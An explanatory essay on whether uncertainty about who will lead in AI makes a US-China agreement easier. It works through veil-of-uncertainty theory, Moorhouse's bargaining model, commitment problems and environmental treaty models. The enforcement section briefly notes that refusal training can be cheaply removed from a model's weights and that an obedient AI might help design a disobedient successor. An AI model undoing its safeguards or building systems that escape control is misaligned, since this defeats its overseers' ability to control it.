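# Does uncertainty about who will lead in AI make early international agreement easier?

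## The argument and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are mainly in the United States and China, and both governments see it as a source of economic and military power. Many researchers and some officials would like the two states, perhaps with others, to agree on limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to develop new systems or a ban on certain military uses. No court or police force can make states keep such an agreement, so it lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it.

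People who favour limits on AI disagree about when governments should agree to them. Some argue that governments should sign while none of them knows who will win the race, because a government that might lose has a reason to accept terms that protect the loser. Others argue that a state should sign only after it has won, or at least pulled clearly ahead, because a rival that still expects to catch up will concede very little.

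*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the case for signing early to AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Forethought compares two ways of approaching an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones. In one, the United States and China agree to share future resources while both are unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. In the other, they make no deal, one power pulls ahead, and the loser has nothing left to bargain with. Forethought likens the early deal to insurance against lightning, which a householder can buy only before the house is struck.

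The idea that uncertainty makes agreement easier is much older than AI. Philosophers and economists have used at least two versions of it, and only one describes a situation a government could be in.

### From ignorance to uncertainty

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, wanted to know how someone could judge a distribution of income impartially. He imagined a person who is completely ignorant of what his own position would be, and who has the same chance of landing in each one. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, credits William Vickrey with the same idea in 1945 and sets out the rule that follows from it. With n positions that pay x₁ to xₙ, and a function v that turns income into satisfaction, the value of a distribution is its average satisfaction:

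V = (1/n) × [v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)]

Suppose one rule pays 50 to each of two people, and another pays 100 to one and 16 to the other. Someone who does not know which person they will be, and for whom twice the money is twice as good, prefers the unequal rule because its average is 58 rather than 50. Someone who values extra money less the more they have (let v be the square root) narrowly prefers the equal split, 7.07 to 7. So ignorance of one's position leads people to choose a moderate rule only if they dislike risk enough, and the same is true of states. Forethought assumes that the United States and China both dislike risk enough.

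The philosopher John Rawls called the device a veil of ignorance, and his version hides more. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls's parties know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or values, or the history of their society. Rawls also barred them from reasoning with probabilities. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only where these do the most for the worst-off. In the example above, that means they would choose the equal split regardless of their attitudes to risk.

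Rawls's reason for this severity also matters for technology races. If the parties to a founding agreement know who is rich and powerful, the powerful can use their "threat advantage" to get better terms. People who want to negotiate from strength are seeking this advantage, which Rawls wanted to remove.

But Rawls meant this veil only as a thought experiment, and no government can put itself behind one. Young (1980) remarked in a footnote to *International Regimes* that real actors will virtually never operate behind such a veil.

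In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan offered a version for real people, which they called the veil of uncertainty. People know who they are, but they are unsure how a rule will affect them if it is general and lasting. A dairy farmer opposes a cut in milk price supports because he knows it would hurt him. He finds it much harder to tell whether he would gain or lose from a general rule against political interference in any price, so he might support one. A lasting rule adds to the uncertainty because it will apply in circumstances that nobody can yet describe. Brennan and Buchanan argued that someone facing such a choice will avoid rules that could turn out disastrously for him. He would not let a lottery pick one citizen to decide who goes to prison, even though his chance of winning would be as good as anyone's.

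Econlib gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them might accept the same rule. Like Rawls, Buchanan holds that rules have authority because people chose them under fair conditions (Liberty Fund, 2013), but his choosers, unlike Rawls's, use everything they know.

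Negotiators have some control over how thick this veil of uncertainty is. A thirty-year ceiling on every country's computing power would leave each government less sure of its own gain than a two-year rule about one type of chip. But the longer the terms will bind, the more a government gains by holding out for better ones.

A lecturer in public choice, writing at Econlib (2010), raised a stronger objection, conceding that a veil of uncertainty may apply to some constitutional rules but arguing that most of them permanently lock in existing political advantages. The writer offered evidence from the United States Constitution and proposed testing the two theories against each other on Magna Carta. The parallel suspicion about treaties is that states sign once they know who has won, and that the winners use the text to keep their advantage.

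Oran Young, a political scientist who worked on agreements about natural resources and the environment, brought the veil of uncertainty into the study of international bargaining. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asked why states succeed in building institutions for some cross-border problems and fail with others that look similar. In his model, which he called institutional bargaining, the parties negotiate over the rules themselves and succeed when they arrive at a "constitutional contract", a set of arrangements that all of them can accept. The model allows for threats, promises and side payments during the negotiations.

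In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he explained how his veil differs from Rawls's. Rawls stipulates that the parties do not know their roles, whereas the veil of uncertainty arises from whatever makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time. A state behind this veil knows its own army and budget but cannot tell whether the rule will help or hurt it in twenty years.

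It is an open question how far this carries over to AI. Young presumed that environmental regimes do not differ fundamentally from others. But Forethought and others think that the AI race could end in lasting dominance, whereas a single season in a fishery does not settle who will own the sea. Young's kind of evidence is also hard to interpret because symmetry between countries can make agreement easier even without uncertainty. He observed that acid rain was a more tractable problem in Europe than in North America because some countries, including West Germany, both produced a great deal of the pollution and suffered from it. West Germany therefore had reason to want a deal even if it was certain of its position. A treaty between evenly matched powers is weak evidence about the effect of uncertainty unless there is some sign that they did not know who would gain.

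### Two things a state may not know

Uncertainty about the outcome means not knowing who will win, while uncertainty about position means not knowing who is ahead now, or by how much. A state can have either without the other. Suppose country A knows from public tests that its best system is six months ahead of country B's, but cannot tell whether B's larger electricity supply will reverse the order within five years. A knows its position but not the outcome. Now suppose B works in secret, so A cannot tell who is ahead, but A owns the only factory for the chips both countries need and will stop supplying B next year. A is then unsure of its position but nearly sure that it will win.

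The case for signing early rests on uncertainty about who will eventually lead, but uncertainty about where each country stands now may well do harm. Forethought suggests, among other ways to hold a deal together, that the two powers grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, because a government that cannot see where its rival stands cannot check whether it is complying.

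Poor information also allows mutual optimism, in which the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If Washington puts its chance at 70% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, both are uncertain about the outcome, yet both may hold out for more than half. Mongin makes the underlying point against Harsanyi that ignorance does not require anyone to assume equal chances, and that different observers may assign different ones.

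Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, examines another kind of uncertainty. Cooperation often requires costly policy changes, and a state may fear that these will weaken its outside option, meaning what it can fall back on without the agreement, and so reduce its bargaining power. In his game-theoretic analysis, uncertainty about this effect is an obstacle to deep cooperation. For example, a government that had closed its largest data centres under a treaty could not be sure how quickly it would recover if the treaty collapsed. Anyone who claims that uncertainty helps agreement therefore has to specify which uncertainty and how deep an agreement they mean.

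### What counts as a lead, and as a limit

People use "leading in AI" in at least four senses. A country may be home to the company whose model does best on tests. It may have the most computing power, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their models. Its armed forces may be furthest along in using AI. Or it may be the country that will eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

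Forethought's argument is about final victory, whereas a lead in models, computing power or military use is a present position, which outsiders can at least try to measure. The gap is the distance between leader and follower on any one of these measures, and analysts usually give it in months. A small gap between the best models does not show that the outcome is open if one side owns most of the chips. A large gap can still leave the outcome open, because the follower may copy quickly and the lead may never turn into dominance.

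Limits are agreed restrictions on developing or using a technology. Talks, emergency hotlines and declarations of shared principle do not count. Scholars of international regimes use a broader category. In their survey, Levy, Young and Zürn treat regimes as social institutions made up of principles and norms, some of them informal, as well as specific rules and procedures. Two states could have an AI regime in that sense without restricting anything.

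Forethought's deal divides future resources, so it is not quite a limit, although a promise to grow at the same pace would restrain whichever side could grow faster. A government might willingly promise a share of distant wealth, or set up a telephone line for accidents, and still refuse to slow down, so evidence that governments make such agreements may not show that they would accept limits.

### The opposing doctrine, and what would tell the two apart

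The opposing doctrine, which took shape in the Cold War, is negotiating from strength: a state should gain or show superiority before it bargains over limits. Its supporters argue that a government hoping to overtake the leader has little reason to accept a restriction that would stop it, and may use the talks to gain time. Once it sees that it cannot win, it has more reason to accept restrictions in exchange for a limit on the leader. The leader can then insist on inspection, and can better survive being cheated. By that stage it also knows more about the technology, and so about which restrictions would be useful. Forethought concedes this last point, acknowledging that early deals give up later opportunities for reflection and understanding. According to the doctrine, a state that signs early may bind itself based on a guess and give up the lead that would have made the other side comply.

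Both camps face a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side may later gain by breaking. Forethought admits that a party that becomes confident it can take most resources for itself would have a strong reason to abandon an early deal. The doctrine's supporters have to explain why a state that has already won would accept limits, and why the loser should trust it to keep to them.

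The two arguments differ most clearly on how a change in the gap between the United States and China should affect the chances of agreement. If uncertainty about the outcome makes agreement easier, a clear and growing American lead should remove the opportunity for it, and a narrowing gap should improve the chances again, as long as the outcome remains uncertain. If strength makes agreement easier, China should be willing to negotiate when the American lead is clear and unwilling when the gap narrows.

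The two arguments also imply different histories. Where the veil of uncertainty made agreement easier, states should have signed limits early, on roughly equal terms, and refusals should have come mostly from states that had just learned they were ahead. Where strength led to agreement, limits should have followed a display of superiority, the weaker side should have made the larger concessions, and earlier attempts should have failed or ended in statements of principle. Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison. If the veil argument is right, people who do not yet know which position they will hold should reach agreement more often than people who do. If the strength argument is right, a known advantage should not make agreement less likely.

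Some cases will fit both arguments. When two equally strong rivals sign after a long race, either their equal strength or their doubts about who would have won could explain the agreement. Perhaps neither argument explains much. A frightening accident, a new inspection method or a change of government may decide when states sign, in which case limits should be about as common with a clear leader as without one.

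## A bargaining model of why even odds favour a deal

In the Forethought paper, Fin Moorhouse uses a small mathematical model to support the comparison with insurance. In the model, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they make a deal first. Each has 10 units of resources today. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both governments know this, and they agree on p, the chance that the United States would win.

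The result depends on how much a government values extra resources. Moorhouse assumes that each government cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units (the value a government places on having them) is then log₁₀(r), which is 0 for 1 unit, 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 4 for 10,000.

At even odds, racing gives each government an equal chance of getting a value of 4 or 0. The average is 2, which is also the value it places on a guaranteed 100 units. Economists call those 100 units the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the guaranteed amount that someone values as much as taking the risk. An even split would guarantee each government 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

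At other odds, the certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. Neither government will accept less than this in a deal. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each has received its minimum:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Share of the total |
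|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

The surplus is largest at even odds and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes sure to win. Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but it must increasingly favour the likely winner as the odds become less even. At 50%, both governments would rather have any split between 1–99 and 99–1 than race. An even split is acceptable to both when p is between about 8% and 92%. At 99%, the United States would demand about 91% of everything.

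*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues, without the algebra, that each power would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. In Moorhouse's model, a 20% chance of winning is worth about 6 units, and a guaranteed 20% is worth 2,000.

The model leaves out haggling over how to divide the 9,800-unit surplus. Either government might refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one, and it could gain more by holding out when the surplus is larger.

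### Why even a leader might sign early

Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's test results will push them to 90–10 in favour of one side or the other. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 either way, so both governments have a reason to sign before the results come in.

Moorhouse offers a proof that even a government already ahead should hurry, though this is less obvious. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news will move this to 95% or 65% with equal probability. By his formula, the surplus today is 8,409. After the news it will be 3,688 or 9,577, which averages 6,633.

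The proof rests on two facts. First, a government that uses its information well cannot expect its estimate of its own chances to rise or fall on average. If it expected to put its chance at 85% next year, it should already put it at 85% now. (Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.) Second, the surplus is a concave function of the odds, so a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them removes. If equal moves in either direction are equally likely, the surplus must fall on average.

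A leader still has a reason to wait, because the least it would accept tends to rise over time. In the 80% example, it rises from 1,585 units to an average of 3,354. If the two governments divided the surplus equally whenever they signed, the leader would gain from delay and the follower would lose. But Moorhouse points out that the follower can offer the leader a big enough share now to make up for what the leader would gain by waiting, and that both then do better by signing at once.

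This measure probably overstates the loss from delay. The surplus compares a deal with never having one, but governments that do not sign this year may sign next year, when there will still be 10,000 units to divide. By waiting, they lose only certainty about the terms. In the 80% example, with the surplus always divided equally, the leader would get 5,789 units from a deal today and either 8,154 or 5,187 from a deal after the news. On the logarithmic scale, waiting is worth as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units to the leader and 2,981 to the follower. Those add up to 9,484, so signing today would leave 516 units that they could divide to make both better off than if they waited.

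So Moorhouse's conclusion still holds, but the loss from waiting is about 5% of the total, not the 18% suggested by the fall in the surplus. A leader would also want 65% of the resources in return for signing now, rather than the 58% it would get from an equal division of the surplus. The stronger reason to hurry is that one side might suddenly win and no longer need a deal.

### What happens under other assumptions

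The calculations that follow apply Moorhouse's method to different assumptions, and he did not make them himself. The most important assumption is that both governments dislike risk. A risk-neutral government, which cares only about the average amount it will get, would value the race at 5,000.5 units at even odds. Two such governments would want 10,001 units between them, but only 10,000 are available, so there would be no surplus. The same is true at any other odds.

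With square-root utility, which implies milder risk aversion than the logarithm, each government would accept a deal at even odds for about 2,550 units. The surplus would be about 4,900, half of what Moorhouse finds with the logarithm. It is hard to say which assumption is closest to how governments think about power. The logarithm implies that a government with a nine-in-ten chance of total victory would settle for 40% of the resources, which seems very cautious. Some governments may also care less about how much they have than about having more than their rival, and they would see little value in an even split.

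The surplus from a deal also depends on how much the loser of a race would keep. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it unclear whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level, which is technically very demanding. Suppose, then, that the loser's nuclear weapons let it keep 1,000 units and the winner gets 9,000. Racing at even odds is now worth 3,000 units to each side, and the surplus falls from 9,800 to 4,000 because insurance is worth less to a country that can survive losing. A leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 73%.

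Moorhouse also assumes that the rivals agree on the odds. If each rates its own chances more highly than its rival does, each will use its own estimate to work out the smallest share it would accept. If Washington puts its chance at 70% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, they would need at least 631 and 251 units on the logarithmic scale, so an even split would still be far better for both than racing. An even split fails if either side puts its own chance above about 92%. A lopsided split may still satisfy both if only one is that confident, but no split will if both are. With square-root utility, the limit for an even split drops to about 70%. Risk-neutral rivals with estimates of 70% and 60% would need at least 7,000 and 6,000 units, so they could not agree.

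So mutual optimism does little damage if governments are as cautious as Moorhouse assumes, but a great deal if they are not. Governments would find it difficult to correct this optimism by sharing information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational leaders misjudge each other's strength because each has private information, which each also has an incentive to misrepresent to get better terms. The capabilities of an unreleased AI system are private information of this kind. A government might exaggerate them to demand a larger share, and the other side, knowing this, would have little reason to believe even an honest account. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis, when policymakers would have huge streams of AI-generated data to deal with and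 little time.

### Sharing the winnings or stopping the race

Moorhouse's deal would share the winnings without stopping the race. His numbers can also be used to value a halt, although he does not do this. If the two governments froze development permanently and each kept the 10 units it has today, each would have a utility of 1, compared with 2 from racing at even odds. A government would accept the freeze only if it thought its chance of winning was 25% or less, and two rivals who agree on the odds cannot both think that. Taken at face value, the model is an argument for sharing the winnings and against stopping the race.

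That changes if racing could end in a disaster for both. Suppose a disaster would leave each side with 0.01 units, a thousandth of what it has now, for a utility of −2. If the chance of disaster is 25%, racing at even odds is worth

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

which is exactly what the freeze is worth. At any higher risk, both governments should prefer the freeze. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning whenever disaster does not strike, it will hold out until the risk reaches about 42%. Even odds therefore help a halt as well, because the more confident government is the one that needs persuading.

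Sharing still looks better over much of this range. If the governments agreed to an even split and kept building, they would prefer a freeze only if the risk of disaster exceeded about 47%. A sharing deal might also lower that risk by giving them less reason to rush.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues present a model for studying a halt. Two states choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and allow the harm to be larger. When the harm is great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest, though in this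 model near-equal rivals are also the most tempted to race. At intermediate levels of harm, both states would prefer a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to stop.

In Moorhouse's model, their 15% would justify a permanent freeze only if a disaster left each government with about two millionths of what it has today. That is close to extinction, which logarithmic utility handles badly because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even the slightest chance of losing everything would outweigh any prize. Whether a halt looks rational therefore depends heavily on how bad governments think a disaster would be, which the model does not determine.

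Most supporters of a halt want a pause rather than a permanent freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to stop development until the critical problems of controlling such systems are solved. If a pause removed the danger and left the odds unchanged, each government would later face the same race without the risk of disaster, which is worth 2. It should then accept the pause even if the risk was small, as long as it did not lose too much by waiting. A government in the lead would worry that the pause would let others catch up. If the pause cut its chance of winning from 80% to 50%, it would agree only if the risk of disaster without it was above about 23%.

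In a comment on Moorhouse's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Michael Dickens wanted a different deal. If the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, he wrote, he would much prefer that they agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus on how to make it safe, and decide afterwards what it should do.

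### Why the winner might not pay

Suppose the two governments agree to an even split and the United States then wins. It would have 5,000 units if it kept its promise and 10,000 if it broke it. China, with 1 unit, could do little to enforce the deal. This is the commitment problem, which Fearon considered one of the two main reasons why rational states go to war when a bargain would leave both better off. A sharing deal is especially vulnerable because the winner makes the main transfer only after it has stopped needing the loser.

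A government that would keep its own promise to share can still gain by signing even if it doubts that its rival would do the same. At even odds of winning, a government with logarithmic utility does better by signing if it sees at least an 8% chance that the rival would share after winning. With square-root utility, it needs to see at least a 42% chance. These figures are not Moorhouse's either, though he does remark that a deal need not be guaranteed to work. They assume a promise that requires nothing of either side until one has won. A government that also had to slow its own programme, or open it to inspection, would need considerably more trust.

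In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when the inability to make binding promises causes bargaining to fail. Suppose one state is weak today but growing stronger. To stop its rival from attacking now, it promises a generous share of whatever they are disputing, both today and in the future. But once it is strong, it will want to renegotiate. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it is still the stronger side.

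Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which in his model is what the two states save by not fighting. In the simplest version, the rising state's chance of winning a war will soon increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction d of what they are fighting over. If the declining state is patient enough, it prefers to fight now when

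Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining state should attack when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. By the same formula, a war that would destroy more than half the prize is never worth starting. That would reassure states with nuclear weapons only if war will still be costly for the rising state once it is strong, as the formula assumes. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could win at almost no cost, and a rival that expected to end up with nothing would gain from any war that left it something.

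It is much less clear whether governments would go to war over this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have turned to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so here. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If they do, they may also see no need to insure themselves against losing a race for it.

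Patell and Guest explain why a likely winner would find it hard to reassure its rivals in the usual ways. A government can stake its reputation on a public promise, but it may care very little about its reputation once it dominates everyone else. It can also make sacrifices to show goodwill. But an aggressive state would gladly make the same sacrifices, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it has won. The state's leaders may also be replaced, or may change their minds once they have so much power.

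Yet they also find that uncertainty makes reassurance easier. If China is not sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence, then American promises only have to reduce China's fear enough that a preventive war is not worth the risk. The rivals might therefore avoid a war without solving the commitment problem, though avoiding war falls well short of sharing resources equally.

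### Holding the winner to the deal

Moorhouse accepts that reputation and sanctions would not be enough, and suggests several other ways to enforce a deal. One is the plan described earlier for the two powers to grow in step. This would work only if they could observe each other, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future to give up a quick gain. Each might also keep a way of disabling the other's AI systems, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. He concedes that a country might secretly amass the technology to break away.

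Powell's condition suggests that this is the right kind of solution, because growing in step keeps power from shifting quickly. But it replaces an agreement that the winner will share the prize with an agreement that neither government will win. That amounts to a limit on AI development, which is harder to justify with Moorhouse's numbers than sharing is.

A second possibility is to renegotiate in stages, much as the Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. The first deal would cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so. A government would risk less by signing such a deal, but it would also get less insurance. Moorhouse points out that whichever side was stronger when the deal expired would get better terms in the next one, and that both might race to be stronger by then. If one side is likely to win within the first 20 years, the follower loses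 most of the protection it signed for.

He also suggests that governments could use AI to bind themselves. They might put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or build systems that would damage their own country if it broke the deal. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal and technical proposal, describes a milder version, in which a state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless that would violate a particular treaty. The proposal lists continuing to enforce promises to share the benefits of AI among the problems that agreements between states will face. A government that relied on such agents for most of its work might have to replace them before it could break its promise.

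This would require technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest observe that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse particular requests, and that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. The rival would have to be sure both that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even then, an obedient system might help design a disobedient successor, or a weapon that works without AI.

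Using money to enforce a promise to share is no easier. Patell and Guest consider having the United States place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its word. But in Moorhouse's model, the winner gains 5,000 units by refusing to share, and everything it owns today is worth 10, so the threat of losing those assets would not deter it.

Moorhouse's most ambitious suggestion is an impartial military force that the two powers would build together. AI systems designed by both countries would control it, and it would be strong enough to deter either from breaking the deal. People have never managed to build such a world police force, partly because everyone would try to capture it. He hopes that AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check, which again assumes that the technical problems have been solved. The two countries might also merge some of their functions,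 as the members of the European Union did with trade and currency, until neither could easily manage alone.

OscarD, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summary, went further and proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence over which both would have some influence. Neither country would then have to trust the other to share after winning. But a country in the lead would have to give up its advantage before it had won, and it would be less willing to do so as its lead grew.

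Moorhouse says he is fairly unsure whether a deal with such high stakes is possible, though more hopeful than not. That may be too optimistic for a promise to share after winning. Arrangements that keep either side from winning outright seem more likely to hold, but they would have to start early and would need the inspection and restraint that governments find hardest to accept.

### Signing before anyone is wise enough

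Even an enforceable deal might be a mistake. Moorhouse regards this as the main objection to early deals, including private ones between individuals. The worry is that people will later see that their reasoning was bad from the start. Insuring a house that never burns down is not a mistake of this kind, because the owners knew that might happen. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts because of this worry. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, while a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

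Governments have more expert advice than the Russian voucher holders did, but they would be deciding on behalf of people not yet born, about resources whose uses nobody can foresee. Moorhouse discusses several safeguards, such as a test of whether the parties understand what they are signing, or a clause that cancels the deal if a later AI system finds that it was badly conceived. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the summary, suggested going further, with the parties agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly.

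Between rival powers, this flexibility would be dangerous. A clause that lets the parties leave an unwise deal also gives the winner an excuse to leave a wise one, and by then the winner may control the AI system that decides whether the clause applies. Vague principles have the same weakness. Terms protect the loser best when they are so clear that nobody can dispute whether the winner has kept them, but the two governments are also most likely to regret such terms.

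A safer approach is to promise less. Moorhouse suggests that private deals might cover no more than, say, 10% of anyone's claim on future resources, and that the great powers could make their own deals more modest too. His model implies that they would lose little by doing so. Suppose the winner promises the loser only 10% of the total, leaving them with 9,000 and 1,000 units. At even odds, this gives each government 87% of the benefit of an even split by the logarithmic measure (63% with square-root utility). The United States would prefer such a deal to racing until its chance of winning reached about 98%, compared with 92% for an even split. The winner would also have less to gain by cheating, since it would already have 90% of the total.

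## Treaty models with and without knowledge of who gains

Moorhouse's case for an early deal assumes that governments dislike risk. Environmental economists have found another reason to sign early that applies even to governments that do not mind risk. Countries that cannot tell which of them will gain most from a treaty all expect to gain about the same, and a treaty between countries with similar expectations is easier to maintain.

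The economists had pollution in mind. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but other countries share the benefit, so each would rather the others made the cuts. Limits on AI would work in a similar way if each country had to give something up to slow down, and slowing down reduced a danger to all of them.

### How the models work

Most of the models are two-stage games in which each country decides first whether to join a treaty and then how far to cut its pollution. The members, whom economists call a coalition, choose the cuts that bring them the largest total benefit, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the usual version, a country considering leaving expects the remaining members to keep cooperating.

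Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, compared three cases that differ in when countries find out how much they stand to gain. With full learning, they know before they decide whether to join. In the other two cases, they decide behind a veil of uncertainty. With partial learning, they then find out before they choose their emissions cuts, and with no learning, they choose their cuts without knowing.

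### An example with three countries

The economists Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, seem to have been the first to study the veil with a game of this kind. In their model, country i receives

θᵢ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − xᵢ²/2

where x is the size of a country's cut and θᵢ is what each unit of cutting, by anyone, is worth to country i. The last term is the cost, which quadruples when a country doubles its cut.

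Let θ be 1 for one country, 2 for another and 3 for the third. Behind the veil, the countries know these three values but not who will get which, so each expects 2. If all three cooperate, each cuts by 6, the sum of the three values, at a cost of 18. The formula then gives these payoffs:

| Value of θ | All three cooperate | This country leaves, the other two cooperate | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
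| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Unknown (expected value 2) | 18 | 18 | 10 |

If the countries know their values, the one with the least to gain leaves the treaty, because it would have to cut as much as the others for a much smaller benefit and would end up with nothing. The other two do not keep a treaty between themselves either, because the country with a value of 2 would get 9.5 with one and 10 without. No other pair is stable, so everyone acts alone and the three countries get a total of 29. If they do not yet know their values, all three sign and can expect a total of 54. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information could leave the world worse off.

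Behind the veil, however, a country expects 18 whether it stays in the full treaty or leaves. The treaty holds only because the model assumes that a country with nothing to gain by leaving will stay. If such countries left instead, two would still sign, and the expected total would be 42.

The model also ends before any country can reconsider. Once the countries learn their values, the one that drew 1 would want to leave, because the treaty gives it nothing. Not knowing their values leads the countries to sign, but something else has to keep that country in the treaty afterwards.

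### Similarity instead of insurance

In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) extended the model to any number of countries. Like Na and Shin, they assumed that governments are risk-neutral, so none wants the treaty as insurance. Three countries certain of having a value of exactly 2 would sign the same treaty, so uncertainty helps here only because it makes the countries alike.

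In Moorhouse's model, risk-neutral rivals gain nothing from a deal because dividing a prize does not make it bigger. In Na and Shin's example, cooperation nearly doubles the total, so risk-neutral governments would gain from a deal, but they fail to agree because their gains would be so unequal. The insurance argument therefore applies to a promise to share the winnings from AI, while the similarity argument applies to a limit that reduces a common danger.

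But if similarity is what matters, uncertainty about the future does little to help agreement between countries that already know they are different. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, shows this with a model of two countries, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China. He measures how hard it is to agree by the smallest payment that would persuade a reluctant country to make the pollution cuts that are best for the two together. If cutting costs both the same, a country needs such a payment when each unit cut is worth more than about 1.41 times as much to its partner as to itself.

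Kolstad draws each country's value at random between 0 and 1. By his rule, one of the two would need a payment in about 71% of cases if they negotiated after learning their values. Neither would need one if they negotiated before, because both would expect the same. Kolstad also describes an earlier two-country model of acid rain, by Carsten Helm, in which uncertainty helps for the same reason. But when the countries know that their costs differ, uncertainty about the benefits may not be enough to remove the need for a payment. A country that can cut at less than half its partner's cost would make most of the cuts under the joint plan, and would need a payment even if the countries negotiated before learning their values.

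The same rule can be used to calculate how even the odds must be for both countries to sign, although Kolstad does not use it for this. Suppose one country will turn out to have a value of 1 and the other a value of 3. At even odds, each expects 8 from cooperating and 6 from acting alone, so both sign. A country whose chance of drawing the 3 is below about 33% will refuse unless its partner pays it, so without payments the treaty is possible only if each country's chance is between about 33% and 67%. With values of 1 and 2, the range is about 24% to 76%.

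Both ranges are narrower than the 8% to 92% within which Moorhouse's governments would accept an even split. A government well ahead in AI probably expects to gain less from restraint than its rival does, so it corresponds to the country that expects the low value. By this argument, a clear but far from decisive lead could be enough to prevent an agreement on equal terms.

### Uncertainty about how much there is to gain

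In all these examples, the countries are uncertain about who will gain. They may also be uncertain about how much a treaty is worth to everyone, and it is harder to argue that this second kind of uncertainty makes agreement easier.

Finus and Pintassilgo modeled countries that all place the same value on each unit of emissions cut but are unsure what that value is. Suppose three countries know that it is either 1 for all of them or 3 for all of them, with equal probability. If they never find out, each cuts by 6 and expects a payoff of 18. If they know, each cuts by 3 when the value is 1 and by 9 when it is 3, and their average payoff rises to 22.5. All three sign in both cases because they are alike, so not knowing the value doesn't help the treaty, and it makes their cuts too large when the value is 1 and too small when it is 3.

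*Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003), a draft, uses a simpler model in which each country either cuts its pollution or does not. The stable treaty has just enough members to make cutting worthwhile for them. If one country's cut brings each country a benefit equal to a fraction γ of the cut's cost, the number of members is the smallest whole number above 1/γ.

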